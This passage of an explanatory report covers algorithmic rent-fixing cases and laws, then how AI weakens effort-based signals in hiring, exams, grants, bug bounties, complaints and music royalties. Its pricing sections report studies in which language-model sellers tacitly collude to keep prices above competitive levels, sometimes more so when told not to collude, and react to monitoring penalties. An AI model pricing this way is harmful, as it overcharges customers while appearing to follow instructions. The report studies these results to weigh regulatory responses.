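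Payments to the states are smaller. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The District of Columbia settled with two landlords for $1.4 million (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*) and with two more for $9.3 million. A federal judge has ruled that the District and four states can still seek fines and court orders, but not damages for residents whom the private settlements already cover (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

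RealPage argues that its federal settlement makes the remaining state claims in the case pointless. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states disagree and have asked the court to let their claims continue.

### California's and New York's laws

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case, because a plaintiff must plausibly allege an agreement but no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

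New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function" for several owners. The law applies whether the data are public or private, as Albertson and colleagues point out. This closes the gap that the federal settlement leaves, but it also bars landlords from using such software even when nobody is colluding.

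That breadth has caused legal trouble. RealPage sued, arguing that its recommendations are speech, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the central provision. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* explains that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which a state may restrict only if the restriction fits its purpose reasonably well. The judge called the decision a "close call". New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). A narrower rule covering only private data might survive more easily, but landlords could still coordinate using public rents.

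No good estimate yet exists of how the settlements or the laws have affected rents. New York's ban was in force for only about nine months before the ruling, and most tenants sign leases for a year. New construction also makes the effect hard to isolate. American builders finished more apartments in 2024 than in any year since the 1970s, and asking rents in Austin fell by roughly a fifth from their 2023 peak, although landlords there used pricing software too.

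### How independent programs learn to avoid a price war

Programs can reach high prices with no private data and no common vendor. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using a simulated market with two sellers. Their products are similar but not identical, and each costs $1 to supply. With 100 potential customers a week, the profits in that market work out like this:

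| Prices | First seller's weekly profit | Second seller's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, $1.93 | $34 | $34 |
| First cuts to $1.66, second stays at $1.93 | $41 | $20 |

Cutting the price to $1.66 earns the first seller an extra $7 that week. But if the cut leads both sellers to charge $1.47 the following week, the first seller earns $12 less than it would have at the high price, so even one week of a price war costs it more than it gained from the cut. If the second seller never responded, the first would earn more by undercutting every week.

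Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs that learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program kept a score for each of 15 possible prices, given the two prices the sellers charged in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the best score, occasionally tried one at random, and updated the score using the profit it made. The programs had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate, but they captured 70–90% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopolist. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level.

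The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or 97 years if prices changed every hour. Some economists, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, also doubt that all such results reflect real coordination, since a program can get stuck on a high price simply because it hasn't tried enough lower ones.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must publicly report price changes within minutes. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both appeared to adopt pricing software, but not when only one did. They had to infer adoption from changes in how each station priced. The two stations may also have used the same vendor, so the finding doesn't prove that independent programs raised margins.

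### Language models as sellers

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed in 2024 that sellers run by GPT-4 and told only to maximise long-run profit quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without needing 850,000 rounds of practice.

Several experiments have since tested how robust this is. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each seller a small version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The sellers didn't know how demand depended on price, and each saw its own past results and usually its rivals' past prices. Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

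| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical models, both told to value future profit | 22% |
| One of the two told to maximise only current profit | 10% |
| One of the two unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A language model against a trained Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three identical language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Two identical models took an average of 195 rounds to settle on a high price. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled, because the Q-learning program kept changing its price and didn't respond to the language model's attempts to hold prices steady. Keppo and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

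That advice looks weak when the different algorithms are all language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers using cheap models from four companies, running each of 11 combinations 20 times. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none, but only because they priced so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing the models didn't reduce collusion by itself. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made markets more collusive. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market.

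Keppo and colleagues found that prices were only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers, but in Lee's experiments four Claude sellers still did almost as well as a monopoly. To predict a market's prices, a regulator would have to know which models the sellers used, and the sellers could change them the next day. All these experiments used cheap or older models, so today's best models could behave differently.

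### What a ban on sharing data can reach

A data-sharing ban works against a common vendor because it removes information that competitors couldn't otherwise get. In the example of the two buildings, the neighbour would go back to seeing only the advertised $2,000, and the secret discount would again attract tenants. Independent programs don't need secret information, because an online shop has to show its price to customers and a rival's program can read it too.

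| Situation | Federal settlement | New York's law | California's AB 325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor uses several landlords' current private data | Barred for RealPage | Barred, but a court has blocked the main provision | Illegal with an agreement or coercion |
| One vendor uses only public rents | Allowed | Barred, with the same block | Illegal with an agreement or coercion |
| Each landlord's own program watches public rents | Allowed | Possibly barred, with the same block | Not covered |

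New York's wording might cover a landlord's own program if the program collects rent data from several other owners. But that would ban a kind of software rather than data sharing, and it would apply only to housing.

Keppo and colleagues present their experiment with unequal data as support for the federal settlement. The support is limited, because the seller with less data couldn't see its rival's posted price, which the settlement lets everyone use. The effect was also smaller when they repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Hiding the rival's past prices from one seller then lowered the markup only from 57% to 42%.

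Hiding public prices from algorithms would mean hiding them from customers too. But customers do not always benefit from more openness about prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers actually charged, including previously private discounts. It hoped to strengthen competition, but prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and the economists who studied the case concluded that the data had helped the sellers coordinate.

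### Restricting what the programs may do

A regulator could instead forbid programs that respond to a price cut by starting a price war. It could test each program before approval by simulating a price cut and observing the response. The results would be hard to judge because competitive sellers also respond to price cuts, often by matching them. If the program uses a language model, the firm can also change its behaviour after the test by editing a sentence in the model's instructions.

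Instructions that look harmless can greatly change the prices an AI model sets. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with two of the prompts written by Fish and colleagues, in the same market with a competitive price of $1.47. The average price was $1.73 with a prompt that warned against undermining profitability, and $1.40 with one that encouraged experiments and mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, so an inspector reading them would have little reason to object to the first.

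A rule could require firms to tell their models not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction in a simulated market, where it hardly helped. Two firms make two products and choose how much to produce rather than what to charge. They can collude by dividing the market, with each dominating one product. Each of three regimes had 90 runs, using three models and the three possible pairs of them. Severe market division appeared in 50% of runs with no rules and in 44.4% when the prompt prohibited collusion. With GPT-5 Mini, collusion was worse on average with the prohibition than without it.

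Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model. Two GPT-5-mini sellers cut their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above their $1 cost, when told to avoid collusion. The two experiments differ in their markets and in the wording of the instruction, and the second had only five runs per setting. Even if the instruction works, a firm has little reason to keep one that removes almost all of its profit, and a regulator would struggle to check whether the firm had kept it.

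### Penalising high prices

The third regime in *Institutional AI* added public rules with penalties. A monitoring program checked production and market shares for signs of market division. A firm first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits in a round, and finally suspension from the market. It could recover its standing by changing its behaviour. Severe market division fell to 5.6% of runs, and the improvement appeared in all six model combinations.

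Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain why with a simple condition:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

A lower chance of being caught calls for a larger penalty, as with harms that victims can't always trace. The monitor in the experiment imposed a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. Real authorities catch firms much less often. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that a price-fixing conspiracy in the United States had at most a 13–17% chance of being caught in a given year. At 15%, the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the yearly gain to deter it.

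The experiment is better evidence that models respond to penalties than that customers would benefit. The notices included instructions to diversify across products, and the researchers measured success largely by whether firms did so. However, some specialisation is efficient when each firm makes one product more cheaply than the other. Firms' profits fell by 16%, but the fines accounted for part of that drop.

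Garra tested penalties that grow with the overcharge, based on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. A fixed fine is the same whether colluding sellers overcharge by 1% or 30%, so once they have decided to risk it, they may as well charge the higher price. Damages tied to the overcharge make each further price increase more expensive. In Garra's version, the program multiplied each seller's accumulated overcharge by a chance of detection, which rose with prices, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The sellers saw their profits after the deduction but were not shown the rule.

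| Measure | Average price | Share of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 57% |
| Warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | 24% |
| Damages linked to the overcharge | $1.51 | 8% |
| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | Below the competitive price |

All four rows use the prompt that produced the higher prices. Each setting had only seven runs of one model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but damages brought prices close to the competitive level without restricting the sellers' software.

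The simulation gave the regulator the competitive price, $1.47, which a real regulator wouldn't know. If a seller's costs rose by 20 cents and the regulator missed it, the seller would have to pay damages just for passing on the increase. Regulators could also mistake a shortage for collusion. Outcome penalties are therefore most practical where costs are easy to observe, as with petrol, whose wholesale price is public.

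Deciding whom to punish is also hard. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. A rule that punished sellers for leading price increases would miss the sellers that gained the most. American antitrust law would have to change before courts could punish high prices that involve no agreement. EU law already prohibits unfairly high prices even without an agreement, but only where the seller is dominant in its market.

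### Changing the rules and the number of sellers

Market rules can make it harder for sellers to coordinate prices, without the use of penalties. From 2011 Austria let petrol stations cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, at noon. Under this rule, a station has to raise its price without knowing whether its rivals will follow, and if it cuts its price, it can't raise it again until the next noon. Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Heimeshoff estimated that the rule lowered prices. Online marketplaces can also show customers the cheaper sellers first. This makes undercutting more profitable, and simulations by Justin Johnson and colleagues suggest that it can break up collusion between Q-learning programs.

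More sellers usually help, but not always. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the share of the monopoly gain that programs captured fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Garra's third seller had a larger effect, but it set its price at random around $1.47 regardless of profit, and few real entrants could afford to do that. Part of the fall also came from ordinary competition, since a third seller lowers the competitive price itself from $1.47 to about $1.38.

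New construction can lower rents even if landlords continue to coordinate. Brian Asquith, Evan Mast and Davin Reed found that new apartment buildings in low-income areas of American cities lowered nearby rents by about 6%. On a monthly rent of $1,800, that is $108, more than the White House's estimate of what the algorithms cost tenants. The reduction is limited to the area near the new building, and construction takes years and often requires changes to planning rules. A landlord that owns many of the existing buildings may also delay new ones to protect its rents.

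Merger control can keep the number of sellers from falling, and it can apply to software vendors as well as landlords. In 2017 RealPage bought Lease Rent Options, a rival rent-setting program. The Department of Justice reviewed the purchase and allowed it, seven years before it sued RealPage. Blocking the purchase wouldn't have stopped either company from pooling its customers' data, but each pool would have covered fewer competing landlords. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger should also check whether it would give firms the same pricing goals, because sellers with different time horizons were less able to keep prices high in their experiment. Merger control can do little in a town that already has only two petrol stations, where it is easier to limit how often they raise prices than to add a third station.

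## Exams, applications and royalties that relied on costly effort

Language models can undermine a selection process even when every applicant is honest, just as pricing programs can raise prices without any seller breaking the law. Employers, universities and funding agencies often judge people by written work partly because it takes effort, and a language model can now produce much of that work in a minute.

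### How effort separates applicants

Suppose a tailored cover letter takes a strong applicant one hour to write and a weak one five hours, because the weak applicant first has to work out what the job involves. Both value their time at £20 an hour. A letter raises either applicant's chance of getting a £600 job by ten percentage points, so it is worth £60 to each of them. The strong applicant writes one because it costs only £20 of time, while the weak applicant doesn't because it would cost £100. An employer can therefore tell them apart by who sent a letter, even if the job involves no writing.

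A costly signal is an action that shows ability or sincerity because it is harder for people who lack them. The economist Michael Spence described such signals in 1973, with education as his main example.

Now suppose a language model lets both applicants produce the letter in one minute, which costs each about 33p of their time, so both send one. If half the applicants are strong, an employer who chooses among the letters hires a strong one half the time instead of every time. The letter would stop distinguishing strong applicants from weak ones even if the weak applicant took five times as long, because the resulting cost of £1.67 is still far below £60. Employers may eventually stop rewarding letters, but applicants have little reason to stop sending them when they cost so little.

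Applicants save time by using AI. The hour a strong applicant once spent on an application produced nothing of value except information about the applicant, so losing that signal matters less if the employer can get the information another way.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on real applications comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short digital jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications.

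Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted its job, from 0 to 18. A proposal earned points for showing that the worker had read the post and understood the task, and lost points if it nearly copied another proposal by the same worker. They scored every application from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and a large sample of later ones. They also used the site's click records to measure how long most workers spent on each application.

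| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut worth as much as one more point of tailoring | $9 | $3 |

(Except for the number of applications, "after" means from late March 2024.)

Before ChatGPT's release, employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. After the release, tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

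A comparison over time also picks up other changes, such as a shift in the jobs that employers post. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated hiring with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The real market hadn't lost the signal entirely, since employers still paid a little for tailoring in 2024.

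In the simulation, wages fell by 5%, but employers as a group lost nothing because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers. Total gains from trade fell by only 1%. The main losers were able workers who charged more and could no longer show employers their ability.

Other studies also find that cover letters now reveal less about applicants, but they differ on who gains. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same site and found that access to its AI tool raised a worker's chance of a callback. Letters improved most among workers who had previously written badly. *Labor market signals* (2026), however, found that better letters brought no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. It also found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed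 more value on good letters written by people.

AI could even make a signal of ability more informative if able workers are also much better at using AI. The economist Bo Cowgill, a guest on the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that the effect depends on conditions like this. Able workers may have that advantage on a long technical proposal, where an expert can spot a model's mistakes, but it is less likely on a letter that takes 90 seconds to produce.

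### AI detectors and false accusations

A teacher who sets a take-home essay has the same problem as the employer. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the answers and gave them better grades on average than those of real students.

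One response is to forbid AI and enforce the rule with detection software. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI's detector, which it released in January 2023 and withdrew six months later, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people wrote for a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, probably because the writers used simpler and more predictable wording.

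The best commercial AI detectors have improved a great deal. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best one they tested wrongly flagged at most about 1% of human-written passages. But even with an error rate that low, many of the accusations can be false if few students use AI. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 80 AI-written essays and nine human-written ones, so about one accusation in ten is false. If AI wrote only 20 of the essays, the detector flags 16 of them and about ten human-written ones, so nearly four accusations in ten are false.

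The errors also add up for each student. If errors are independent and the error rate is 1%, a student who honestly writes 30 essays during a degree has a 26% chance of at least one false flag, falling to 3% at an error rate of 0.1%. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose writing style resembles a model's.

A plagiarism checker can show the page a student copied from, but an AI detector usually gives only a score, which neither the teacher nor the student can verify. Drafts and a conversation about the essay are better evidence, but a teacher who has to question the student in person to confirm the score has already begun to replace the detector with an oral exam.

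### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted the use of AI. New York City paused for a year the use of generative AI by students from preschool to eighth grade, about 600,000 children or two-thirds of its students. Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that there are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. High-school students may use AI for a few purposes, such as learning how it works. Teachers may not use it for grading.

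Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on school devices for the year. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after taking a course in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The idea is spreading. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes school board candidates in Chicago signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

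Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By August 2023, leaders in both had moved towards allowing it. The new restrictions would be harder to reverse because organised groups of parents and teachers support them.

AI is also harder to switch off than it was in 2023, because companies have built it into search engines, slide software and translation tools. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs but didn't name the programs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google Search, but Klein points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that students can hardly avoid reading them. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns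 for caution about AI in schools, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Two months later, Google announced plans for an on/off switch for AI in schools (Jiang, *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, 2026). That fits Clancy's argument, although Google may have had other reasons.

Blocking AI on school devices, even perfectly, would do little to make essays written at home a reliable measure of ability, because students can use a phone or a family computer. In class, teachers can already see whether a student is using a chatbot. But parents also wanted the bans because they worried about screen time, privacy and children's mental health, and the bans may do more to address those concerns.

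### What research finds about AI and learning

Bans also block uses of AI that might help students learn. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence in November 2026. Their repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education, but they counted only 52 as strong tests of cause and effect. Most of the newer studies took place in universities, and many concerned science or computing, so their results may not apply to primary schools.

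The review distinguishes students who have AI produce their work from those who use it to explain material or guide practice. Students who used it for explanation or practice tended to get better results, but neither kind of use consistently improved learning. In one experiment, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI, then did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another study, American college students who used AI mainly to draft their essays produced better ones while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it.

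Students on an American maths platform could paste text problems into a chatbot more easily than graph problems. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time practising text problems than graph problems, and then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. This suggests that some students had used AI to skip the practice. Without a supervised test, the school might have thought students were getting faster.

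Walker and colleagues also found that some students learned more when they used chatbots to study unfamiliar material. In a few American studies the gains lasted between three days and a week, and nobody has yet shown that they last longer. A blanket ban on chatbots stops these students as well as those who copy answers, and a teacher usually can't tell from the finished homework which kind of student wrote it.

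### Assessment that a chatbot can't sit

Supervised assessment is an institutional reform that lets students keep using AI except while they are being assessed. A student whose grade depends on a supervised exam gains nothing by having AI write a practice essay, but still benefits from having it explain a difficult chapter. The university doesn't have to detect AI use in work done at home, because that work no longer decides the grade.

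The University of Sydney supervises some assessments to confirm what students can do, and generally lets students use AI in the rest. Many American universities have gone back to handwritten exams in "blue books", the booklets that students used before laptops. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the campus shop at the University of California, Berkeley, had sold 80% more of them over two academic years.

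An oral exam can also test whether students understand something they wrote at home, but it takes more staff time. Having two examiners question each of 200 students for 20 minutes takes 133 staff hours, compared with 67 for one marker who spends 20 minutes on each essay. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for about $15 in total. Of the students surveyed, 70% agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it.

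Supervised exams also measure less than coursework does. In three hours, a student can show knowledge and quick reasoning, but can't spend weeks in an archive, abandon a bad idea or revise a long argument. Dissertations develop these skills, which many graduates need at work. Timed exams also favour people who write quickly and stay calm, while oral exams can disadvantage students who stammer or are working in a second language. A university that assessed students only by supervised exams would keep its grades reliable but test a narrower set of abilities. A short oral exam on a dissertation, similar to those long used for doctorates, avoids much of this loss.

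Ending remote exams also burdens candidates who live far from a test centre, because they have to travel. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most of its remote exams from March 2026 because it couldn't keep up with cheating, some of it using AI.

Restricting AI tools for only a few hours can support a supervised exam. During China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, which more than 13 million students took, companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance stopped their chatbots from answering questions from photographs. This inconvenienced other users only briefly. The restriction could help because everyone sat the exam at known times, a few companies ran the popular chatbots, and invigilators already kept phones out of the hall.

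### Limits on grant applications

Making writing easier also creates a problem for readers, whose work takes as long as before. A researcher can generate a grant application in an afternoon, but several experts still have to spend hours judging it.

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, said that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. It responded with two rules that took effect that September. The first, a use rule, bars applications substantially developed by AI. The second, an institutional reform, limits each researcher to six applications a year, whatever tools they use. The cap is easier to enforce because officials only have to count applications, while the use rule requires them to work out who or what wrote the text.

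The cap stops extreme cases but affects few other applicants, since only 1.3% submitted more than six applications in 2024. For the same reason, it does little to limit a general rise in applications. If 10,000 researchers submit two applications each and the agency can fund 4,000, one in five applications succeeds. If AI leads all of them to submit six, the agency receives 60,000 applications and one in 15 succeeds.

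A lower cap would make researchers save their applications for their best ideas, which would restore some of the lost signal. It would also hurt people who need several attempts. The NIH counts a joint application against every lead researcher named on it, so a senior scientist close to the limit has less reason to share the lead with a newcomer.

The European Research Council bars applicants whose proposals score poorly from reapplying for a year or more. This is closer to Spence's mechanism, because applying is riskier for people with weak proposals. However, expert reviewers often disagree, so the rule sometimes shuts out a good researcher with an unusual idea.

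### curl's bug bounty

Since 2019, the maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, had run a bug bounty, which paid people who found security flaws in it. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws by the time Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced that it would close at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg reported that more than 15% of reports had once been genuine, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people sent plausible reports of flaws that AI had invented. Three or four members of a small security team spent half an hour or more on each report. If three people spent half an hour each, the team used about 10 person-hours per genuine flaw when 15% of reports were real, and 30 when 5% were.

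Ending curl's bug bounty removed the financial incentive to send careless reports, but people could still report flaws. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have been more harmful because it would also have blocked useful ones. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of problems in curl, and the maintainers fixed dozens of them.

In spring 2026 Stenberg said that the junk reports had almost stopped. Good reports, nearly all of them prepared with AI, were arriving faster than before, which left the team with a backlog of real flaws to fix. AI models had also improved, so the end of the bounty may explain only part of the change. Ending the bounty also took income away from independent researchers who had earned it through careful work.

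A refundable deposit might have kept the bounty open. For example, the program could pay $500 for a genuine flaw and require a $20 deposit with each report, which the reporter would lose if the report was wrong.

| | Careless reporter, 2% of reports genuine | Careful researcher, 60% genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per report with no deposit | $10 | $300 |
| Expected gain with a $20 deposit | −$10 | $292 |

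The deposit deters careless reporters but hardly affects careful ones. However, researchers must trust the maintainers to judge reports fairly, and $20 is a lot of money for a student in a poor country. Some people who find a flaw by accident would also keep quiet rather than pay to report it.

### Complaints that anyone can write

Making writing easier can help, because the effort it took sometimes kept out the wrong people. The effort of writing a complaint is a poor guide to whether it is justified, since a customer whose bank has treated them badly may write poorly and a fluent writer may have a weak case. Mills finds that AI already helps some British consumers structure and clarify their complaints to financial firms, and expects it to help more people understand their rights.

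AI is also producing long complaints full of irrelevant legal arguments. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms for free, estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its initial assessments. Professional representatives, who can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation, had sent replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. Heavy use of AI also seemed to make some people less willing to settle, so more cases went to an ombudsman for a final decision.

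Australia's equivalent body has raised similar concerns about AI. It received more than 30,000 cases in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% from a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. It is unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

Britain's ombudsman is free for customers but has charged professional representatives since April 2025. After ten free cases a year, they pay £250 per case, or £75 if the customer wins. The fee limits mass-produced complaints regardless of what software wrote them, though it wasn't a response to AI. In the fee's first three months, representatives brought 30,800 cases, down from 36,600 a year earlier, according to Newswav's *Ombudsman receives fewer complaints about scams and ‘unaffordable’ lending*. Some of the 30,800 cases predated the fee and weren't charged, so its full effect was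 probably larger.

The fee can also deter representatives from taking reasonable cases over small sums. A representative on 30% earns £300 if a customer wins £1,000. After the fee, the representative can expect to profit only if the chance of winning is above about 53%, compared with about 15% for a £5,000 claim. A customer with a 40% chance of winning £1,000 may therefore have to complain alone. AI makes that easier than it used to be, so the reform partly relies on the tool that caused the extra work.

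### How a shared royalty pot pays for fake plays

Music streaming royalties also depend on effort, namely the time a listener spends. Most services put a share of their subscription income into one pot and divide it in proportion to plays. This works reasonably well when a play means someone chose to listen, but a program can play songs all day without a listener.

Take a pot of $1 million and 1 billion genuine plays, so that each play earns a tenth of a cent. A fraudster opens 1,000 accounts at $10 each and has them play the fraudster's own tracks 50 million times in a month. Each account plays a track every 52 seconds, which is feasible because services typically count a play after 30 seconds. The fraudster's share is

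50 million ÷ 1,050 million × $1 million ≈ $47,600

After paying $10,000 for the subscriptions, the fraudster makes a profit of $37,600. The honest artists who share the pot bear the cost, as low-risk members do in an insurance pool that charges everyone the same price.

AI makes the fraud harder to spot. A single unknown song with 50 million plays would attract attention, while 100,000 songs with 500 plays each might not. According to a 2024 US indictment, Michael Smith of North Carolina spread plays across hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected more than $10 million in royalties over several years. In 2017 Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would earn $1.2 million a year.

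A service can instead divide each account's money only among the artists that account plays. If $7 of each $10 subscription goes to artists, a fraudster who pays $10,000 for the 1,000 fake accounts gets back at most $7,000, however often the accounts play the tracks.

| Measure | Fraudster's royalties | Profit after subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pot, no filter | $47,600 | $37,600 |
| Shared pot, filter removes half of fake plays | $24,400 | $14,400 |
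| Shared pot, filter removes 80% of fake plays | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Each account's $7 follows its own plays | $7,000 at most | −$3,000 at best |

The service can apply this payment rule without having to recognise AI music or fake listeners. A criminal who takes over real people's accounts can still steal royalties, since the victims pay for the subscriptions, but the rule limits the theft to $7 per account each month.

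### Deezer's labels and filters

The French streaming service Deezer has concentrated on detection. It said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and lets users filter them out. They account for only 1–3% of plays. In 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent, and Deezer withholds royalties on plays it identifies as fraudulent.

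Labels let listeners choose music made by people, and filters keep human artists from having to compete with thousands of generated tracks for places in recommended playlists. A new payment rule can't do either. But an AI label doesn't identify fraud, because some people choose to listen to AI music and a fraudster's accounts can play human recordings. Deezer also has to keep updating its detection for new music generators, while a payment rule works the same way whatever software made the song.

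Changing the payment rule also redistributes money among honest artists. A 2021 study for France's Centre national de la musique estimated that paying artists from their own listeners' subscriptions would cut the income of the ten biggest artists by about 17%. Classical music would gain about 24% and rap would lose about 21%, because rap fans play more songs per subscription. Artists outside the top 10,000 would gain about 5% on average, which for most of them is a few euros a year. Record companies with many stars therefore have a reason to oppose the change even if they dislike fraud. SoundCloud has paid many independent artists this way since 2021, but the largest services still pool all subscribers' money.

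A less disruptive reform is to cap the number of plays per account that count towards royalties. Deezer has adopted a cap of 1,000 a month in some of its agreements. With that cap, only 1 million of the 50 million fake plays in the example would count, and the only genuine listeners affected would be the heaviest.

Spotify introduced a different threshold in 2024, under which a track earns no recording royalties until it reaches 1,000 plays in a year. This saves the cost of paying out a few cents at a time and makes it pointless to spread fake plays too thinly. But a fraudster with 50 million plays can still meet the threshold by using fewer tracks, while the rule denies royalties to a new musician with 900 real plays.

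### Who the new costs keep out

Newcomers often lose out when an institution judges people by their track record instead of their writing. On Freelancer.com, the obvious alternative to judging proposals is to use reviews of past work, and Cui and colleagues found that employers relied on reviews more as the tailoring of proposals became less informative. But Galdin and Silbert estimated that reviews and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. An employer who relies on reviews may therefore turn away able beginners without getting much better at choosing among the rest.

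Application fees have a similar effect. Suppose each application costs $2 and the job is worth $100 to the worker. An experienced worker with a 10% chance of getting the job expects to gain $8, and a weak one with a 1% chance expects to lose $1. A talented newcomer without reviews may also have only a 1% chance, so the fee keeps that person out too. The newcomer would need an average of 100 applications, or $200 in fees, to win the first job and begin building a record.

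Free allowances can reduce this problem. The British ombudsman's ten free cases let a small firm start without paying, while a firm that files thousands still pays for nearly all of them. The same approach could work for applications if the institution checks identities. Otherwise, one person could open many accounts and claim the allowance on each.

Employers can also test the work itself. Paying five finalists $20 each for a short trial would cost $100, about as much as the typical winning bid on Freelancer.com, so a trial makes little sense for jobs on that site. For a permanent job with a salary of $50,000, the same trial would cost 0.2% of the first year's pay. A supervised trial would let someone with no track record show ability that a cover letter no longer shows, as long as the employer doesn't use AI-written letters to choose the finalists.

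## Finding software flaws faster than they can be fixed

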